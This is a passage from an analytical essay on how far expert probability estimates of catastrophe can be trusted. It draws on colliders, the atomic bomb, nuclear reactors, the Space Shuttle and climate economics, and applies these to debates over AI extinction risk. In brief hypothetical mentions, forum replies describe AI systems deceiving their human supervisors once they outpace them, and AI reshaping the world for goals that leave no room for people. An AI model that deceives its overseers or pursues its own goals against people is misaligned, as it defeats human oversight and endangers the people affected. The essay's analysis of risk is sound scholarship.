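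Hickman and the critics disagree less than it first appears. In a 2026 introduction to their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel. They object only to basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A person can accept that objection and still follow Hickman's advice to state a number, so long as the number comes with an account of the evidence.

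### What disagreement shows

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or something close to it at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. His conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything is too strong, because people can disagree about one question and agree about many others.

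Experts sometimes appear to disagree only because they define terms differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The Institute's panel estimated 0.3 per cent. But the 272 experts counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and an event can cause such losses without killing anyone. Forecasters may also be assuming different government policies.

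Even real disagreement is only part of a field's uncertainty. If analysts combine experts' distributions with equal weights,

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' averages.

If ten experts all name 2050 as the most likely date for some event, give or take thirty years, they agree with each other but each is very uncertain. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and the experts' own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation across the panel's questions, so looking only at how far the experts differ would miss about half of it.

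Specialists in more mature fields disagree too. The 22 ice-sheet researchers, who had much the same training, considered why Greenland and West Antarctica have been losing ice faster. For Greenland, 18 attributed this largely or entirely to outside influences such as warming. For West Antarctica, they split almost evenly, with seven giving more weight to outside influences, seven blaming mainly natural variability, and eight weighting the two equally. Discussion settled little, since few of them changed their answers after seeing the group's first results.

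A stronger sign that a field is immature is that experts who disagree cannot name an observation that would settle the matter. Glaciologists who disagree about cliff collapse know roughly which observations would settle it. The concerned and sceptical groups in the AI study had to search for such observations, and their different worldviews suggest that they would interpret many of the same events differently.

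More knowledge can also make experts less certain. Between a 2012 elicitation and the 2018 workshops, the range of sea-level rise that ice-sheet experts thought credible for a given amount of warming widened, although models and measurements had improved. Bamber and colleagues call this *negative learning* and attribute it mainly to research that revealed how complicated the ice sheets are. The narrower 2012 range had understated how much the experts did not yet know.

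## What if the risk analysis itself is wrong?

Analysts can understate their own ignorance, as the ice-sheet experts of 2012 did. The probability they publish usually leaves out the chance that their analysis is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very unlikely catastrophes, this chance can matter far more than the calculated risk.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

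Suppose a report concludes that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. This is really the chance of the catastrophe *if the argument in the report is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

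P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report contains only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if there is one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed. Analysts who conclude that a catastrophe is impossible have shown only that P(X | A) is zero. With the same two guesses, the risk would still be one in a million.

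The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, for which there is usually the least evidence. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't show any danger. If this chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, only double the reported figure. To choose between these values, one has to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem if nobody had made the argument.

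Some readers worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. This reply is less helpful for a new technology when people have suggested a way it could cause disaster that nobody can confirm or rule out.

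The correction raises the estimate in these examples because the reported risk is so close to zero. The same formula would lower the estimate if the analysis had found catastrophe almost certain. Ord and colleagues think the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. But this assumes that serious flaws are rare, which is doubtful in a young field. In the invented AI attack, the four steps had a combined probability of 0.4 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the list of steps is badly wrong, and a 3 per cent chance of disaster if it is, the total is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 3, or about 1.2 per cent. If the chance of disaster when the list is wrong is only 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 0.3 per cent.

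Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look partly at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. However, Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physicists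 may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular argument, they split it into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model contains the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid, the Earth and any other bodies that matter. The calculation turns all this into a chance of impact. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct, then

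P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If the three probabilities are given invented values of 99, 95 and 99 per cent, the argument has about a 93 per cent chance of being sound. A theory is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most asteroids. The formula assumes that mistakes in the calculation are independent of the theory and model. This is a simplification, because people have more chances to make mistakes when a model is complicated.

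This split includes ordinary error, which the usual distinction between parameter and structural uncertainty leaves out. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software used imperial units where another team's expected metric ones. Nurses and doctors get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the medicines they give, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in real use have found mistakes in most of them. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. Many of these errors, such as bad rounding, are harmless, so they overturn conclusions less often than the raw rates suggest.

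Errors of theory are rarer but harder to guard against. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A geologist who left it out today would be making a mistake in the model, but Kelvin's mistake was in the theory, and he could not have found it by checking his work.

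### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others feared "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

The main evidence of safety comes from cosmic rays, particles that have been striking the Moon, the Earth and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. None of these bodies has turned into strange matter. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the chance of disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, on Long Island, below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But the analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake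 would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk it had calculated.

The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets were destroyed this way, people on the surviving ones would find no such disaster in their planet's past. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the earlier argument. Correcting this serious flaw lowered the estimated risk, which supports the point that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

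At the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, the concern was mostly about black holes. Physicists had assumed that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. When two of them suggested using the collider to *test* Hawking's prediction, critics asked how anyone could rely on it for safety. Giddings and Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments:

1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate quickly.
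2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, so it could not have survived if they were dangerous.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A second argument helps because it can hold when the first fails. If each of three independent arguments has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10,000. The arguments about black holes come from the same two authors and share some background physics. The third is still valuable because it relies on observed stars and would hold even if Hawking were wrong.

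Ord and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. Suppose people would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it is. They seem too pessimistic here, because even if all three arguments failed, a disaster would still require the collider to make black holes and those black holes to grow fast enough to destroy the Earth. But they are right that someone should have to argue for the figure rather than assume it.

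*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A physicist may derive such a number from accepted theory, but it is useless as an estimate of the actual risk, because nobody can be that sure of the theory. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

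Very small probabilities are not always suspect. Ord and colleagues point out that people who run lotteries give reliable odds of less than one in a million. The organizers can do this because they designed the draw and have held it many times.

### Two calculations from Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the physicists designing the atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. An explosion hot enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air would release more energy, which might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Edward Teller's early calculations were alarming. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that his colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in them that made the danger look much greater than it was.

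Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case for safety in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed about the highest rate that seemed physically possible, with every reaction releasing a large amount of energy. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose more energy than it gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started" at any temperature.

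They were less certain by the end of the report. The margin of safety became small at the highest temperatures, and some "less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. They wanted more research because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their conclusion has held, and in 1979 physicists calculated that even igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about twenty times its actual amount of heavy hydrogen.

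Eight years after the report, scientists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test of March 1954. They predicted 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and 4 to 8 according to Ord and colleagues. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

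This was an error in the model. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute much to the explosion. But lithium-7 also reacted and supplied much of the energy. The designers missed this reaction even though they understood nuclear physics well and had every reason to be careful.

The bomb's designers wanted the most likely value, which left no margin to absorb a mistake. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Exaggerating the known reactions would not have protected anyone against a forgotten one, but they were also more careful about looking for others. In their 1946 report, they checked whether hydrogen from steam over the oceans, or the products of the first reactions, could keep the fire going.

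### Reactors

Engineers have enough experience with nuclear reactors to compare predicted accident rates with observed ones. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to put the chance of a terrible accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

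The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, used fault and event trees instead of opinion to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had then run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and no core had melted. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It said its probabilities of deadly accidents could be too high or too low by a factor of five. It admitted that there was "no way of proving" it had considered every important sequence of failures, though it thought a serious omission unlikely.

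In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared such predictions with experience. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, and three accidents had damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Fukushima accident damaged three cores, bringing the total to five.

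At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the chance of three or more is only about 1 to 4 per cent. If the true rate were five times higher, three accidents would not be surprising. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a very different design. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

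The estimates look worse for the most serious accidents. Analysts had typically put the chance of a large radioactive release at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which implies about 0.1 releases in the history of nuclear power, but there had been two to four. To get more data, Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, most of them much smaller. The losses followed a power law in which an event ten times as costly was only about five times as rare. Accidents that cost more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the older risk studies implied. Part of that gap may exist because the 1975 estimates of property damage left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity.

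Sornette and colleagues suspect that the main error is in the model. Analysts usually treat each reactor as a closed system and represent poorly how one failure sets off others. At Fukushima, the same earthquake and tsunami hit several reactors together. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also finds that analysts have underestimated such cascades. After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70 per cent, but the proportion that became very costly hardly changed, which suggests that operators had become better at preventing incidents than at stopping them from spreading.

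The 1975 study was better at identifying weak points than at measuring the total risk. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, a review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for hiding the uncertainty. The NRC disowned the summary in early 1979. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The 1975 study had named both as important sources of risk.

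Experience later revealed failures that engineers had not fully recognised in 1975, such as leaking pump seals and single causes that disable several safety systems at once. A later NRC study advises caution about estimates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of what the analysis may have missed. This applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, since below a certain level, a lower estimate mainly means that the analysts could think of no more failures to include.

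### The Space Shuttle

In 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

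NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. The fleet flew 135 times in all, so about one flight in 68 ended in disaster. Feynman wrote after the first loss, so the 110 later flights are a better test of the estimates he collected. One Shuttle was lost in those flights, compared with 1.1 losses implied by the engineers' figure and about 0.001 by the managers' figure.

The managers' error is hard to classify as one of theory, model or calculation, because others in the same organisation had roughly the right answer. *Challenger* was lost because a rubber seal failed, and *Columbia* because a piece of foam had damaged its wing. According to the blog post *Feynman's Challenger appendix*, engineers had recognised both problems as serious, but managers dismissed their concerns. Ord and colleagues call the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for *expectation bias*. As one remedy, they suggest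 having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that there is a danger, and then having each team criticise the other's work. AI companies that assess their own products have a similar motive to find them safe.

Someone might object that the Shuttle's engineers had solid evidence that nobody has for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and relied partly on judgement. But they could examine seals from earlier flights and understood what would happen if one burned through. Their experience shows that good estimates don't require a long record of disasters, though they may require some knowledge of how the disaster would happen.

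### Fears that proved too high

Experts also overestimate danger. Teller's first calculation was one example, and early fears about recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, are a better-known one. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments. They worried that common gut bacteria might pick up drug-resistance genes or genes from tumour-causing viruses, and then spread among people. The following year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions.

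The feared epidemics never happened. Biologists found more evidence that weakened laboratory bacteria survive poorly elsewhere, and the US government relaxed its rules over the following years. The early fears were based on an incomplete understanding of what the bacteria could do, but it is hard to tell how exaggerated they were because the scientists did not agree on a probability that could be checked later. The precautions may also have prevented some accidents, at least at first.

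A general problem with learning from past cases is that lists of famous errors contain too many underestimates. An accident may expose an underestimate, and an official inquiry may then explain it in detail, but people who overestimate a risk take precautions or abandon the technology, and nobody finds out what would have happened. Most people have also never heard of the bombs that exploded with about the predicted force, whereas Castle Bravo and the Shuttle are famous because they went wrong.

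There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some errors are never discovered. An analyst who underestimates a 1-in-1,000 risk will probably never be caught, because the accident will probably not happen. And no list could include a case in which physicists wrongly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, because nobody would have survived to record it.

For these reasons, the cases show that serious flaws occur even in careful work by experts, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require a complete set of analyses, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Climate science has something close to such a set for global temperature. Of the 17 old projections that Hausfather's team checked, 3 failed even after the team corrected for emissions and other influences, a failure rate of about 18 per cent. AI risk analysts have no such set, so they have to borrow a rate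 for P(not A) from other fields or guess.

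## Does ignorance make catastrophe more likely or less?

AI risk analysts can only guess how often their arguments fail, so some people instead draw a conclusion from our ignorance. They admit that nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out, and from this some infer that there is no reason to worry, while others infer that disaster is almost certain.

### No knowledge, no worry

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen draws a reassuring conclusion from our ignorance about AI. Nobody had much idea what would follow when printing or fossil fuels began, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He writes that human extinction is a distant possibility, but that every other future we might imagine is too, and the possibility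 of extinction should therefore not impress us very much.

Cowen also suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everyone dies is shorter and easier to tell than one in which billions of people gradually adapt to a new technology. The story of extinction may therefore sound more convincing even if it is less likely.

Cowen favours work on alignment and has funded some of it, but he opposes slowing AI down. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because Americans' long period of safety and slow technological change is ending anyway. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he still opposed slowing AI, arguing that America's enemies won't slow theirs.

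In 2023 Cowen also challenged people who worry about AI catastrophe to produce a mathematical model. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. He said that people who fear COVID or climate change can point to many models, which anyone can examine and which scientists test against data. He said he could not find one from twenty years of serious discussion about AI and extinction.

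Researchers have since built models of some AI risks, such as cyber attacks, but nobody has tested a model of extinction against data. The comparison with climate change supports Cowen's argument less than it seems to, because although climate models have a good record on global temperature, there is no tested model of how moderate warming might lead to famine, war and collapse. If people should worry only about catastrophes that a tested model predicts, they should also ignore the risk of collapse from moderate warming.

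The replies to the forum post show how hard the challenge is to meet. One reader built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse once they are better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. By that reader's account, Cowen agreed that the model was not actual evidence. Another reader thought that any such model would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Cowen himself appeals to Hayek when he urges people to distrust their long-run predictions. It is hard to argue both that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that people who worry about them must produce a model.

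### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and tests each candidate on a hypothetical case in which astronomers have seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

No starship has ever approached before, so it is unclear which past cases to count when estimating the risk. Perhaps things that kill all of humanity are so rare that we should assume a low risk until someone gives us a strong reason not to. It is also unclear which cases to count for AI, which could be classed as an invention or as a more intelligent species. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, but by Alexander's rough count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor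 about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time.

Extinction might instead be one of a hundred possibilities, which would give it a 1 per cent chance if all were equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium. But this method would lower the estimated risk whenever someone thought of another possibility, even though the starship would be no less dangerous.

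A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked where the evidence would probably be. The last candidate, giving a probability of zero to any claim nobody can prove, ignores this. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander is right that ignorance can't show that things will be fine. Cowen correctly says that every specific scenario is unlikely, but this does not support his argument. When someone drops a glass on a stone floor, each particular pattern of fragments is extremely unlikely, but the glass will probably break. In the same way, many unlikely scenarios could add up to a substantial risk of extinction.

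Cowen is also less agnostic than he claims. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-run prediction he thinks nobody can make. His point about the plane is stronger, because it compares AI with realistic alternatives rather than with perfect safety. But it does not settle how fast to develop AI, since people who have to leave an island can still wait for someone to inspect the plane.

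Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that Cowen has been challenging people worried about AI safety to make predictions that others can invest in. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This is evidence that they were right about AI's growing importance. Cowen accepts that point and, according to a Cato Institute transcript, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Markets are a poor test of the disagreement about extinction, because nobody who bet on extinction would be alive to collect if they were right.

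### Counting possible futures

Ignorance can also seem to make disaster almost certain. In the discussion on LessWrong that shminux started about extreme probabilities, one reader sketched the argument as follows:

1. Someone who is completely uncertain about the future should expect the atoms of the solar system to end up in a random arrangement.
2. Almost none of the possible arrangements contain anything that people value.
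3. So complete uncertainty about the future implies almost certain doom.

The reader called this an oversimplification and added that the original uncertainty might be unjustified. The argument has the same flaw as the list of starship stories. Both use the *principle of indifference*, under which someone with no reason to favour any of n possibilities gives each a probability of 1/n. This works for a fair die, because its six faces are physically alike. In most other cases, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities.

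The woman driving 40 kilometres to the airport knows only that her speed will be between 40 and 80 kilometres an hour. If she treats every speed in that range as equally likely, she has a 50 per cent chance of driving faster than 60, and so of arriving in under 40 minutes. But she could just as well treat every journey time between 30 and 60 minutes as equally likely, which would make her chance of arriving in under 40 minutes one in three. She knows equally little in both cases, and has no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

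For AI, the choice of what to count makes a much larger difference. Counting arrangements of atoms gives a chance of extinction close to 100 per cent. Counting two outcomes, extinction and survival, gives 50 per cent, and counting a hundred scenarios, one of which is extinction, gives 1 per cent.

Alexander rejects the last of these calculations but proposes a similar rule. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. By this rule, a person who knows nothing about AI would give a 50 per cent chance to each of three statements: that AI will kill everyone, that everyone will survive and become rich, and that AI will change very little. These add up to 150 per cent, but the total can't exceed 100 per cent because at most one of the statements can be true. Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for his own estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction,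 which he says comes from thinking about the question at length.

Counting arrangements of atoms also gives absurd results in other cases. Almost no arrangement of the atoms in a kitchen includes a person making tea, yet people make tea every day, because tomorrow's kitchen develops from today's rather than being drawn at random from all possible arrangements. Most bridges stay up even though they could collapse in countless ways. Similarly, another reader of the LessWrong discussion pointed out that doom could happen in a great many ways and still have a tiny total probability.

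A better argument for doom relies on a theory about how AI works. A very powerful system might reshape the world to suit its goals. If few possible goals leave room for people, and developers can't control which goals a system acquires, the outcome would probably be bad. People can dispute this theory, for example by arguing that training doesn't pick goals at random, because it rewards systems for doing what people want.

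In the LessWrong discussion, one reader compared humanity to the pilot of an airliner whose only working control is the throttle. The pilot can't predict where the plane will come down, but knows that it will and that few of the possible landings are good. Others asked how anyone knew that humanity was in this position, since a ship that nobody can steer just drifts harmlessly. The pilot has good reason to be afraid because he knows about gravity and the ground. Finding out whether AI is more like the airliner or the ship likewise takes knowledge of AI, which counting possible outcomes can't provide.

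### Can anyone be very confident?

shminux drew a more modest conclusion from the immaturity of the field. Since AI safety is pre-paradigmatic and full of unknown unknowns, shminux thought that estimates between 10 and 90 per cent were reasonable, but that anything more confident went beyond what people understand.

In reply, a reader pointed out that the distance between two probabilities can be misleading. By Bayes' rule,

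odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.01 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999, and 1 per cent to odds of 1 to 99. Going from the first to the second multiplies the odds by 101. Going from 10 per cent (1 to 9) to 90 per cent (9 to 1) multiplies them by only 81, so it takes less evidence.

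Suppose two independent pieces of evidence are each ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Together they would raise an estimate of 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, and an estimate of 10 per cent to about 92 per cent. So two people who say 10 and 90 per cent may disagree less about the evidence than two people who say 0.01 and 1 per cent.

This is a problem for shminux's limits because evidence too weak to change the odds by much can't move a person who starts near zero into the range between 10 and 90 per cent. Some extreme starting points are reasonable. In the 1740s there was no agreed theory of electricity, but people could still be almost certain that the next spark from a rubbed glass rod would not burn down Paris. The limits also can't apply to every claim in an immature field. If twelve people each name a different month of 2035 for the arrival of AGI, and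 each prediction must get at least 10 per cent, the total is at least 120 per cent.

Limits on confidence are more reasonable when the confidence comes from the field's own arguments. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of doom on the basis of a long chain of untested reasoning has allowed almost no chance of a flaw in that reasoning. One of the more pessimistic readers put the chance of doom somewhat above 90 per cent and left roughly 10 per cent for mistakes in the whole picture, while admitting that this might be too much humility or too little. Another reader suspected that people who are unsure speak up less, which would make a field look more confident than it is.

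### Where people start

If weak evidence barely changes people's views, those views depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. bgarfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this to explain why people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse.

A reasonable person who has just heard of a new danger, bgarfinkel suggests, might give it something like a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If they studied it thoroughly, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of becoming less worried. These numbers are consistent because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by their likelihood. For example, a 90 per cent chance of later estimating the risk at 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of estimating it at 91 per cent average out to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10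 per cent.

Climate researchers have been able to study their subject far more than AI researchers have. So investigation may have reduced concern about climate change, while concern about AI has stayed near its starting level for lack of similar investigation. Someone who expects better understanding to make AI less worrying can therefore still be right to worry about it more than about climate change today.

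This explanation depends on the 10 per cent. bgarfinkel notices that some people seem to start close to 50 per cent and ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. Others, including bgarfinkel, start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises writers who give a surprising claim a "nontrivial" probability without offering much new evidence for it. That criticism is fair if the claim was implausible to begin with, but people disagree about whether extinction from AI is, and bgarfinkel admits it is unclear how to choose a starting point.

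### Ignorance about the size of the harm

For a quantity such as temperature, one can calculate how ignorance affects the risk. Suppose future warming is normally distributed around a best estimate of 3°C, and anything above 6°C would be a catastrophe. If the standard deviation is 1°C, the chance of exceeding 6°C is about 0.1 per cent. If it is 1.5°C, the chance is about 2.3 per cent, so being less sure makes catastrophe much more likely. But if the best estimate is 7°C, widening the standard deviation from 1°C to 2°C lowers the chance of exceeding 6°C from 84 to 69 per cent. In this example, greater uncertainty moves the chance of catastrophe closer to 50 per cent, whether it started above or below that.

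Uncertainty can also raise the expected harm even when it is symmetric. Wagner and Zeckhauser compare a guaranteed 3°C of warming with an even chance of 2°C or 4°C. If harm grows with the square of the temperature, the guaranteed 3°C causes 9 units of harm, and the gamble causes an average of (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The average is higher because the extra degree in the bad case adds more harm than the missing degree in the good case prevents.

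*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes can make the expected loss infinite, a result known as the *dismal theorem*.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change, with today's consumption set to 1. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), so it is worth more to people who have less. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The amount people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit in the future is then

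β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where Y is the natural logarithm of C, β is a discount for the passage of time, and E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

If Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But economists have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, so they should average over many normal curves, some narrow and some wide. The result is a Student t distribution. Far from its centre, nearly all of the probability comes from the widest curves.

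The chance of exceeding four scale units is about 0.00003 under a normal distribution. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to very little data, it is about 0.014, more than 400 times as high. Part of the difference is that this t distribution is wider overall. Rescaling it to the same standard deviation as the normal distribution still gives a chance of about 0.003, nearly 100 times that of the normal distribution.

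This is a fat tail, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly. Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probability shrinks more slowly than an exponential function. Wagner and Zeckhauser use a stricter definition, under which some of Weitzman's fat tails are only "heavy".

Under the t distribution, the expected loss is unlimited because the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability falls. Each further unit of Y in the bad direction divides consumption by about 2.7, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth about 7.4 times as much when η is 2. Between 10 and 11 units from the centre, a normal curve falls by a factor of about 36,000, so these futures add almost nothing to the average. The t distribution falls by less than a third over the same range, so each step adds more to the average than the last. The expected loss remains unlimited for any finite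 amount of data.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman doesn't recommend this, and he limits the loss by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. How much people should give up then depends heavily on that value. Weitzman argues that it can matter more than the discount rate, which economists had spent much more time debating.

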